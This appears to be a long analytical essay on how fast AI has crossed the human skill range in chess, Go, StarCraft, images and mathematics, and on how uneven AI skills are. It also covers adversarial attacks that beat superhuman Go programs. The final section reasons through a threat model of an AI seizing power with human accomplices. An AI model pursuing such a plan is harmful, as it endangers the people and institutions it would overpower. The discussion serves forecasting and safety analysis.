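| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Better than the top-ranked player, 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional level, 2018 | About 20 |
| Labelling images | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

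### Chess

Chess has the best data, because Elo ratings put people and programs on roughly the same scale. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures the crossing from 1957, when the Bernstein program became the first that could play a complete game. A graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec puts a machine of that year at about 800 points, a beginner's rating. The crossing ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, above Garry Kasparov's human record of 2851. Magnus Carlsen later raised the human record to 2882. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 doesn't count as the end of the crossing by this measure, since a player can win one match without being the stronger player overall.

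The average pace was therefore:

(2882 − 800) / 49 ≈ 42 points a year

At that pace, a program that equals the champion takes a little over two years to build a 100-point lead, which gives it an expected score of 64%. A 400-point lead takes more than nine years.

Extending this line from Rybka's rating gives about 3,500 points for 2020, and the best program that year had 3,558. METR's *Q* (2026), a note on whether AI has sped up discovery, also tracks the open-source program Stockfish. A third party runs 20,000 games between each version and one old opponent on the same machine, so faster computers cannot explain any improvement. Stockfish gained about 675 points between 2013 and 2026, roughly 50 a year, with no sign of acceleration. Chess programs seem to have improved about as fast after leaving the human range as they did while crossing it.

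The early figures are uncertain. Moravec gave no source for his 800 points, and another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1,000 in about 1950, which would lower the average gain to about 34 points a year. Modern programs earn their ratings almost entirely against other programs, so nobody knows their exact lead over people. Still, no plausible correction for these problems would reduce the 49 years to five.

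### How the other endpoints were chosen

Early Go programs didn't play in tournaments and so had no ratings. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, therefore relies on informed guesses, including some by the Go programmer David Fotland, which suggest that programs could outplay beginners by 1987. She bases her endpoint on two results from 2017. In May, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. In October, DeepMind announced a version that had beaten May's in 89 of 100 games. Under the Elo formula, if May's version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the new one would win more than half.

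StarCraft is a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, dates beginner-level play by machines to the game's release in 1998, based on private conversations with people who write programs for it. His endpoint is December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. MaNa had apparently finished 13th in that year's championship circuit, so the result put AlphaStar among strong professionals but not above the best. In 2019 it could beat 99.8% of players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019), but that doesn't establish that it could beat the champion. The comparison also depends on whether the program may give commands faster than human hands can. The 20 years between Korzekwa's dates also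 span two different games, since AlphaStar played the sequel, StarCraft II.

In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion Marion Tinsley in 1994, before Tinsley withdrew because of illness. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* treats this as near equality. It describes its data as somewhat unreliable, but finds that AI took at least 33 years to cross the human range. In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his team worked out how either side can guarantee a draw from the starting position, so draughts has a skill ceiling, and Tinsley was already close to it.

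Image recognition crossed the human range fastest, but its human data is the weakest. In the annual contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a program had five guesses at what each picture showed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the untrained human level at 19% wrong, the median for five people who tried the task for the paper with no time limit and got between 11% and 26% wrong. It set the trained level at 5.1% wrong, the result of the better of two annotators who had studied the categories. The program AlexNet passed the untrained level in 2012 with 15.3% wrong, and a Microsoft system passed the trained level in 2015 with 4.5%.

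Few people practise sorting photographs into a thousand categories, so nobody knows how good a human champion would be. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* used different thresholds, counting twice the human error rate as beginner level and half of it as superhuman, and found that machines took four years to cross the human range instead of three. It also found that programs for limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker, took 18 years to go from above-average play in 1997 to unbeatable play in 2015.

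### The dispute over AlphaGo

In a 2021 discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, the two sides of the debate about gradual progress argued over AlphaGo. Yudkowsky regarded it as a leap that should have surprised anyone who expected smooth progress. Christiano replied that Go had improved quickly because almost nobody had invested in it before, and he asked Yudkowsky to look at the whole curve:

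1. From 1980 to 2015, Go programs improved by about one stone a year. A stone is a unit of handicap, which Christiano used here to mean a fixed number of Elo points.
2. By 2012, the best programs had reached the level of a strong amateur, four or five dan.
3. About four years later, the first version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger, and one of those stones came from running it on more hardware.
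4. That version was only one or two stones short of the best humans.

On these figures, AlphaGo was close to the old trend when it reached the level of the best human players. DeepMind's best later system gained about another eight stones, and Christiano first estimated that this put it five or six years ahead of that trend.

Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen the graph's unit in hindsight to make AlphaGo seem predictable. He thought Elo was the obvious measure, and that going from amateur five dan to the top professional rank was an enormous step for four years. Christiano replied that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and redid the calculation in Elo. DeepMind rated its best system about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. At the old rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five, which put the system 11 years ahead of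 the trend. Christiano then subtracted at least two years for extra hardware and some more because self-play exaggerates rating gaps, but his final guess was still about ten years, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5".

I would not call either of them simply right.

Christiano's curve explains how AlphaGo caught up with people, and Yudkowsky's surprise fits what happened afterwards, when Go programs passed through the slightly superhuman stage in only months. AlphaGo's successor scored 89 out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of about 363 Elo points. It made that gain in about five months, while chess programs took more than eight years to gain as much.

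Chess is a partial test of the argument about investment. Christiano asked whether neural networks had produced a visible jump in chess ratings, and Yudkowsky guessed that they had, though he said he had no strong opinion. Stockfish began using a neural network to judge positions in 2020, but METR found no acceleration in the program's ratings. Programmers had been improving chess programs for decades, so fewer neglected improvements remained. A single gain of 100 points could still go unnoticed in a 13-year average, so the finding supports Christiano only moderately.

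### What people learned from the machines

A rating forecast doesn't predict how a machine will play. When AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, professional commentators at first took one of its moves for a mistake. Carlsen has called AlphaZero, DeepMind's later chess program, his "hero", and observers saw its influence in his games. AI Impacts suspects that Carlsen's record rating is higher than it would have been without machines to learn from, which would mean that the top of the human range rose after machines had passed it.

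Chinook settled an argument that was almost two centuries old, according to Discover's *The next jump in artificial intelligence*. An 1800 article had claimed that White could win from a particular draughts position, and players had disputed the claim ever since.

Poker programs have made strange bets, some brilliant and some silly, and onlookers could tell which were which only by watching who won over many hands. In 2002 the program PsOpti confused most of its human opponents with unconventional bets, but one strong player beat it by exploiting its failure to adapt to him. In 2015 the program Claudico once bet $19,000 to win a pot of $700, and it finished with fewer chips than the professionals. Its successor Libratus beat four professionals by a wide margin in 2017, and one of them said it felt as if the program could see his cards.

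### Mathematics from 2021 to 2026

In 2021 OpenAI gave a model basic word problems. It scored 55%, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. By 2023 OpenAI's best model scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam.

In July 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold* reports that the model scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, and that OpenAI had built it for general reasoning, not specifically for the contest. Some of the teenage contestants scored higher. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had once asked the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson whether a system that won gold would be able to do anything a human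 can. Sanderson expected it to be one more benchmark. In June 2026 Patel told him in *Grant Sanderson* that he had been right.

AI systems next attempted research problems. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten unpublished problems from their own work in a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI believed about six of its solutions were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. When the organisers tried publicly available models, the models produced confident proofs of all ten problems, but experts accepted only two.

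In the first half of 2026, AI systems also settled open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve one that was 60 years old. In May, OpenAI resolved the better-known unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart.

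That summer an early version of OpenAI's Astra solved ten major open problems, using roughly $2,000 of computing in total. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two models already on sale could then also solve at least one of the ten. Some of the ability existed before anyone thought to test for it, so announcement dates make progress look more sudden than it was.

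The famous problems fell in autumn:

- On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million.
- On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. One proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.
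- On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and governs how prime numbers are distributed.

The September and October results took very different amounts of effort. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI used a large swarm of AI agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing. For the October release, The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Nearly all the October results came from one agent answering one prompt. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and the manuscripts form 372 groups of results, so the model failed on most of what it tried. But the results covered 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics in one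 ranking by importance, which Mowshowitz (2026) cites in *New Math from OpenAI*.

Alpöge's proof was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two groups of Lean experts confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Alpöge says that he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances involving some mathematics beyond his command. The Fields Medal winner James Maynard says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody yet fully understands the proof.

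### How fast mathematics was by comparison

In mathematics, AI took about five years to go from the level of primary-school children to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In chess, machines progressing at the average pace gained around 210 rating points in five years, roughly the gap between an ordinary grandmaster and a world champion. AI moved fastest through the top of the human range in mathematics. The mathematician Timothy Gowers judged that during 2026 it rose from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of an experienced mathematician and then a top researcher, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

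METR's note, dated 14 August, was written while this was under way. As a crude measure of progress, METR counted solutions to problems on lists that mathematicians had drawn up earlier. On Ben Green's list of 100 open problems, just under two a year were solved from 2019 to 2025. Another two and a half had been solved in 2026 by mid-August, and AI was responsible for one and a half of these. METR saw some acceleration in mathematics but called this evidence weak. It also noted that six Millennium problems remained open and that progress in lowering the exponent of matrix multiplication showed no sign of speeding up.

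That exponent measures how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size, so lower is better. It had fallen from 2.8074 in 1969 to about 2.3713 in 2024, with almost no change after 2010. Less than eight weeks after METR's note, OpenAI's October release lowered it to 2.25. By AI Impacts' formula for measuring jumps, the drop was about 13 years ahead of the average pace since 1969 and about 700 years ahead of the pace since 2010. Both figures pass the ten-year mark that AI Impacts used, and someone who had extended METR's graph in August would not have predicted the drop.

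Mathematics has no Elo rating, though, so its "five years" spans several different skills. The mathematician Daniel Litt points out in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that contest problems call for a small set of techniques, and that a professional might take longer than a gifted teenager to solve many of them. Research allows any method, so a system could be further along in contest mathematics than in research, or the reverse.

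*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) quotes a broader objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who says that AI is starting to automate proof but that there is very little evidence it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel agrees but notes that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability. Both points matter to a forecaster because AI has passed the best humans at settling many well-posed questions but has not been shown to match them at deciding which questions are worth asking.

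### Why some crossings are faster than others

The width of the human range partly explains how quickly machines crossed it. In the image contest, the odds of a correct answer were about 4.3 to 1 for the untrained group and 18.6 to 1 for the trained annotator. Elo ratings also measure odds, with 400 points for every factor of ten, so the gap is about 256 points, compared with 2,082 for the chess range. At the average speed of chess programs, crossing a range as narrow as the image one would take only six years. The conversion is crude because the two scales measure different things, but it suggests that machines crossed the image range quickly largely because the people being compared were close in skill. Width cannot explain the fast crossing in mathematics, where the gap between a nine-year-old and Gowers is at least as large as any in chess.

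Automatic checking seems to speed up a crossing only when the AI system can learn from the results. Developers can then reward the system for right answers without paying people to grade them. A computer can check a formal proof, and Patel thinks this is a large part of why mathematics moved so quickly. Chess has always had automatic checking too, since the rules determine who has won, but for most of those 49 years the leading programs could not learn much from their results, and people had to write the improvements by hand.

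Even when a computer can check the results, AI may not speed up progress. METR found that the discovery of security flaws had accelerated sharply by August 2026. The file-transfer program cURL had 9 reported flaws in all of 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June, and the encryption library OpenSSL went from 6 to 39 by early August. But METR saw no clear acceleration in seven measures of algorithm efficiency, though a computer can check most of those by running the program. METR suggests several possible reasons, including that people spent far more on hunting for flaws and that AI companies keep their best algorithms secret.

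Computers are also limited in what they can check. The introduction to Patel's interview *Terence Tao* notes that Copernicus's theory of circular orbits around the Sun predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the old Earth-centred theory. A training process that rewarded accurate predictions would have rejected the better theory.

Self-play gives a system an endless supply of opponents at its own level, which is much of the reason AlphaGo's successors improved so quickly. In backgammon, a program taught itself to play very well in the early 1990s, and machines took about two decades to cross the human range, compared with four in chess. Self-play suits games with exact rules and a clear winner, but is harder to set up for running a company.

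Money probably matters as well. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* records that DeepMind and StarCraft II's publisher announced their project on the game only in November 2016. AlphaStar beat MaNa about two years later. Most of the 20 years in the table passed before any large company had made a serious attempt. Money may have mattered in mathematics too, where OpenAI's results began after the company had spent heavily to train base models with a loss below 0.8.

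These explanations are hard to separate because the fast crossings tend to be recent, well funded and made by systems that learn. CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* describes a chart, with data up to 2023, in which AI reached human level sooner on newer benchmarks than on older ones. On a benchmark released in 1998, AI didn't reach human level until 2015. This fits the idea that the date matters most, but the chart measures the time from a benchmark's release to human level, not the time from beginner to champion.

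Half a dozen cases cannot support a precise rule. Most of them are games, and researchers could time only completed crossings, which leaves out fields where progress has been slow. The cases do show that machines don't always take decades to cross the human range and don't always cross it quickly. In a well-funded field where a computer can check the answers, the recent cases make it reasonable to plan for only months between a system that matches the best humans and one that is clearly better.

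### Whether general systems will follow narrow ones

All the game programs were narrow, but Grace (2015) argued in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* that general AI would probably also take some time to cross the human range. If a general system is a collection of skills that each cross the range gradually and at different times, the system as a whole should not cross it much faster than the individual skills do.

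She also gave reasons why this might fail. Progress in chess may have come mostly from faster hardware, while general AI might depend more on better algorithms or more data. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware. For human brains she made a very rough estimate of 300 points per doubling in size:

1. Brain sizes typically vary by about 10%, so a doubling is a change of about seven standard deviations.
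2. Brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, so seven standard deviations of size go with about two of intelligence.
3. A difference of that size in intelligence might be worth about 300 Elo points.

A system that gained 300 points per doubling would cross the whole chess range in seven doublings, while one that gained 30 to 60 points would need 35 to 69. Grace called each of these correlations problematic, and a pattern among people whose brains differ slightly in size may not hold for a brain twice the size. But the estimate shows how a different kind of system could cross the same range several times faster.

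Mathematics is the first good test for general systems, because general language models crossed the human range there, and did so much faster than narrow programs did in chess or Go. This is evidence against using the game figures as a guide to general systems. The same models may not be crossing every other field at the same speed. Patel expects AI research to go next, because developers mainly care whether a new training recipe works, and they can test that by experiment. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests instead that the kind of intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that the same models might still struggle to plan a wedding.

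## Whether superhuman skill in one field carries over to others

AI models have overtaken most mathematicians. Whether they will soon overtake chemists and lawyers too depends on how closely different skills are connected within one system. A chess program's skill doesn't carry over to anything outside chess, while a language model's skills do seem to be connected, but loosely enough to leave some odd gaps in its abilities.

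### Narrow and general performance

The best-known way of separating the two kinds of performance comes from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates a system on how well it performs compared with people and on how wide a range of tasks it covers. Its examples date from September 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
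|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as 50% of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least as good as 90% | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least as good as 99% | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, the protein-folding program AlphaFold | None yet |

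Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the highest level it reaches on most tasks, so a Competent system may still be superhuman at a few of them. They don't specify what share of tasks counts as "most". A system that beats everyone at eight tasks out of ten, but is only slightly better than an unskilled person at the other two, would be Superhuman if "most" means 80% and only Emerging if it means 90%. The team expects the right figure to be very high but below 100%, since people with general intelligence can't do everything well either.

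The scheme is less helpful for systems just above human level, because its top level has no gradations. A chess program one rating point better than Magnus Carlsen would be at the same level as one 700 points better. The scheme also treats a system as either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) objected to this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* and proposed five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

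### Why a chess rating predicts so little

Stockfish searches through possible chess moves and scores the positions they lead to. Its programmers have made it stronger by improving how it searches and scores. It can't translate a letter, because it accepts only chess positions and produces only chess moves, and knowing its exact rating wouldn't help anyone predict that.

A training method can carry over to a new field even when the skill doesn't. DeepMind used the same learning procedure to train AlphaZero on chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But it trained a separate network for each game, and no network could play the other two games.

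During pretraining, a language model learns to predict court judgments, computer code and chemistry papers with a single network. Training adjusts the same set of numbers for all of them, so an adjustment that helps the model follow a long argument in one subject may well help in the others. Later training can have a similar effect. A model that learns to check each step of a mathematical proof may also get better at finding faults in software.

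Claude Fable 5.2's improvement at controlling robots suggests that some skills carry over to other fields, but people noticed that case because it was striking. Researchers need scores from many models on many tests to find out how much skills generally improve together.

### The common factor in test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, explained this pattern. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the same idea to AI by treating models as the test-takers. He gathered scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the possible scores were missing. Eight benchmarks had enough data to compare every pair, and all 28 correlations were positive, ranging from 0.42 to 0.96.

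He extracted the common factor as follows:

1. He rescaled each benchmark so that a model's score measured how far it was above or below the average model.
2. He calculated the correlation between every pair of benchmarks.
3. He found the weighted sum of the scores that varied most from model to model. Statisticians call this the first principal component.
4. He calculated what share of all the variation in scores this one sum accounted for.

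If there are K benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r, the share is:

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With five benchmarks, the share is 20% if they are unrelated and 100% if they match perfectly. Krakauer found a share of 90% using the 19 models that had taken all five benchmarks, which covered mathematics, code, science and general knowledge. In tests on people, the share is usually between 40% and 60%.

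Other researchers have found strong common factors in different samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *One Capability or Many* (2026) reports 79.4% for a set of leading models. Epoch AI's capabilities index relies on the same regularity to summarize a model in one number.

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, partly because the methods differ. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains that factor analysis separates what a test shares with the others from what is unique to it. A principal component doesn't separate the two, so it can pick up quirks of individual benchmarks, such as an unusual answer format, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

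Part of the correlation arises because newer models are better at almost everything. To account for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and looked only at how far each model was above or below the line. The average correlation between benchmarks was still 0.71. Putting that into the formula gives (1 + 4 × 0.71) / 5, or about 77%, which matches the share he found. So a model that is unusually good at mathematics for its release date also tends to be unusually good at code and science.

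The common factor doesn't explain why models that score well in one field tend to score well in others. The models may share some general reasoning ability, or they may have learned from much the same text. A developer that can afford more computing power than its rivals would also do better in every field. If money is the main cause, a developer that spent its whole budget on mathematics might produce a model whose mathematics scores predicted little about its skill in other fields.

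The factor may also be getting weaker. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024. By then developers had begun training models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer thinks one group of skills may have started to separate from another, but says four models are too few to confirm it.

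### Skills that nobody has tested

A set of benchmarks can have a strong common factor even if one of them measures an unrelated skill. Suppose every pair of ten benchmarks has a correlation of 0.9. The common factor then accounts for 91% of the variation. If an eleventh benchmark is added that is unrelated to the rest, the share falls only to 83%, which is still higher than the figure in *One Capability or Many*.

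In that example, the researcher could spot the odd benchmark by checking how strongly each one correlates with the common factor. In the study of 156 models, every benchmark's correlation with the factor was above 0.76, so the factor accounted for at least 58% of the variation in each (0.76 squared). But nobody can make this check for a skill that no benchmark measures.

Existing benchmarks are also a biased sample of skills. Their designers prefer questions that a computer can mark, and developers train their models to do well on popular benchmarks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (May 2026), which builds on the Levels of AGI, criticizes current tests for not covering the full breadth of human thinking. The study of 156 models likewise concluded that many benchmarks measure the same thing. If so, ten high scores may provide little more information than two or three.

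*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes a test whose results most forecasters would have predicted wrongly. The test contains 85 visual puzzles of 17 kinds, such as counting tangled loops or separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 did best of the six AI models tested, with 10.6%, and failed every puzzle in 11 of the 17 kinds. Claude Fable 5 was one of the strongest models at reasoning and code when the paper came out in July 2026, but it solved only three of the 85 puzzles.

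The six models also tended to succeed on different puzzles. Even someone who knew which ones GPT-5.5 could solve would have had trouble guessing which ones Claude Fable 5 could.

### Elementary questions

AI performance is also uneven on more ordinary tests. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* (2026) reports that the best model in 2025 scored 93% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 81.2% for human experts. Yet the top model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. In February 2026, the company Opper asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Forty-two wrongly said to walk, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

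In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for such failures to build Google's test of elementary questions. They started from model mistakes that users had posted on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Each question also had to be simple to explain, easy for an ordinary person and surprising for a leading model to fail. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Each question belongs to a family of four close variants.

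The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of the questions, their average fell to about 86%. The least reliable model scored 80 percentage points lower when it had to be right every time than when it had to be right at least once.

The top five models succeeded on every family when given several chances at each, so they had the necessary ability but didn't use it every time. A small error rate matters in long tasks. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 5% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

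Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual questions than with text. A forecaster could therefore guess that a new model will be weaker with pictures than with algebra. Google says models have improved significantly on the exam over the past six months.

The 86% figure doesn't measure reliability on easy questions in general, because the researchers chose questions that models had failed. People make careless mistakes too, and few would get through the whole exam without one. But a person who can prove a new theorem rarely has trouble counting coffee mugs, whereas we can't safely assume that these models can do easy tasks just because they can do hard ones.

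### Uneven skill within one profession

Skills might be more even within a single kind of work than across fields. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks without human help. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, adds figures for technical questions and building environments.

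| Task | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

Success rates also vary across the broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

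These rates don't by themselves prove that the agents' skills are more uneven than a person's, since a human engineer might also find it harder to write serving software than to watch a training run and report problems. But they do show that an overall figure can be misleading about particular jobs. OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and a manager who relied on that number would expect too little of them in some jobs and too much in others.

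Choosing what to work on seems to be another separate skill. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. One researcher had no confidence that the human advantage would last.

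A system can also be much better at one skill than at another that a benchmark treats as the same. METR found in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written repairs that pass SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, a system that scored 80% on the benchmark would have repaired only about 40% of the faults to the maintainers' standard. Passing tests and writing code that maintainers would accept are related skills, but developers can use automatic grading to train directly for the first, while the second depends partly on human judgment.

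### Go programs that lost to weak players

These gaps may remain even as models get stronger. By 2022, the best Go programs had been superhuman for about five years. That year, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength.

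The adversary played Go so poorly that human amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo by luring it into surrounding some of the adversary's stones with a chain that joined into a ring. The adversary then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late, and lost the whole chain. The trick was simple enough for a person to learn. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

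Amateurs could beat the adversary, the adversary could beat KataGo, and KataGo could beat every human who didn't know the trick. A single rating for each player can't describe this cycle. The Elo formula assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C.

The obvious remedy is to train the program against the trick. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each against a newly trained adversary:

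- KataGo's developers had added positions containing such rings to its training. The new adversary still won 91% of games.
- The researchers trained attackers and defenders in turn for nine rounds. A new attacker won 81% of games against the final defender.
- They built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, in case the original design was at fault. The adversary won 78%.

Some defences worked against the old attacks, but none withstood new ones. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same trick, so the programs had learned to avoid particular examples without learning the general idea.

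KataGo's strength is an average over games against opponents who are trying to play well. The adversary looked for the rare positions where KataGo plays terribly, and such positions hardly affect its average. So a system's average strength doesn't determine how badly it can do at its worst. A slightly superhuman system might outperform every expert on ordinary problems and still lose to someone who has studied its weaknesses. Finding those weaknesses takes plenty of practice against the system, though, and the Go researchers could play as many games as they liked.

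### Whether benchmarks overstate real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses time horizons to argue that tests overstate what AI can do at work. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR calculates it from tasks that a computer can grade. In early 2026, METR's chart put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at four hours for an 80% success rate.

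Naam finds much shorter horizons at the same success rate in the companies' own usage data, about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for failures caused by ambiguous requests, impossible tasks or faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

Naam thinks the main reason for the gap is selection, because a benchmark needs tasks with a clear right answer and real work has fewer of those. METR was aware of part of the problem. It times skilled programmers who are new to the task, and a specialist might finish up to ten times faster, but that isn't enough to explain the gap. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

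One reply is that 80% is an awkward threshold for messy work. Suppose 15% of tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length. To succeed 80% of the time overall, an agent must complete 94% of the remaining tasks, and it may manage that only on very short ones. Naam's adjustment is meant to deal with this, and he says uncertainty about its size doesn't change his conclusions much.

A better reply uses OpenAI's figures for lower success rates, which look very different. In March, its agents completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October, they completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Because they succeeded more often on tasks twice as long, their horizon at this level of success more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

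Infobae reports that 27 of the 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. In another survey, OpenAI asked staff how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months and, in a separate question, what share of its members. The median answers were 30% of the computing power and 40% of the members.

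Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to what work agents can do unsupervised. His figures and OpenAI's are compatible if agents are quickly getting better at difficult tasks but only slowly becoming reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* shows the same pattern. Whether ability or reliability matters more depends on the use. A hospital would need far more than 80% reliability before it let an agent prescribe drugs, while a criminal who can attack a thousand companies might accept a 1% success rate.

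### Two conclusions about danger

Some people find this unevenness reassuring. A large undertaking such as seizing power needs many different skills, so a system that lacks one may fail however good it is at the rest. Suppose a plan has ten independent stages, and a system has a 99% chance of success at nine of them but only 25% at the tenth. Its chance of completing the plan is 0.99^9 × 0.25, or about 23%. Even if it became perfect at the other nine stages, that chance would rise only to 25%. Defenders could also look for a system's weaknesses and exploit them, as the Go researchers did.

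By the same calculation, if the system's chance at the tenth stage rises from 25% to 95%, its chance of completing the whole plan rises from 23% to 87%, even though it has improved at only one stage. A human accomplice could have the same effect by doing that stage for it. Ngo's point that people will do whatever AI can't applies to crimes as well as to jobs. Uneven skill therefore gives more protection against a system acting alone than against one that people are helping.

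Others conclude that unevenness makes a system harder to predict. People tend to acquire skills in a familiar order, so an employer who hires a chemist can guess much of what else that person knows, but AI systems often don't follow that order. Morris and colleagues warn that the order may matter for safety, since a system that became very good at chemical engineering before it was good at ethical reasoning could be dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* records Yudkowsky's remark, made when OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

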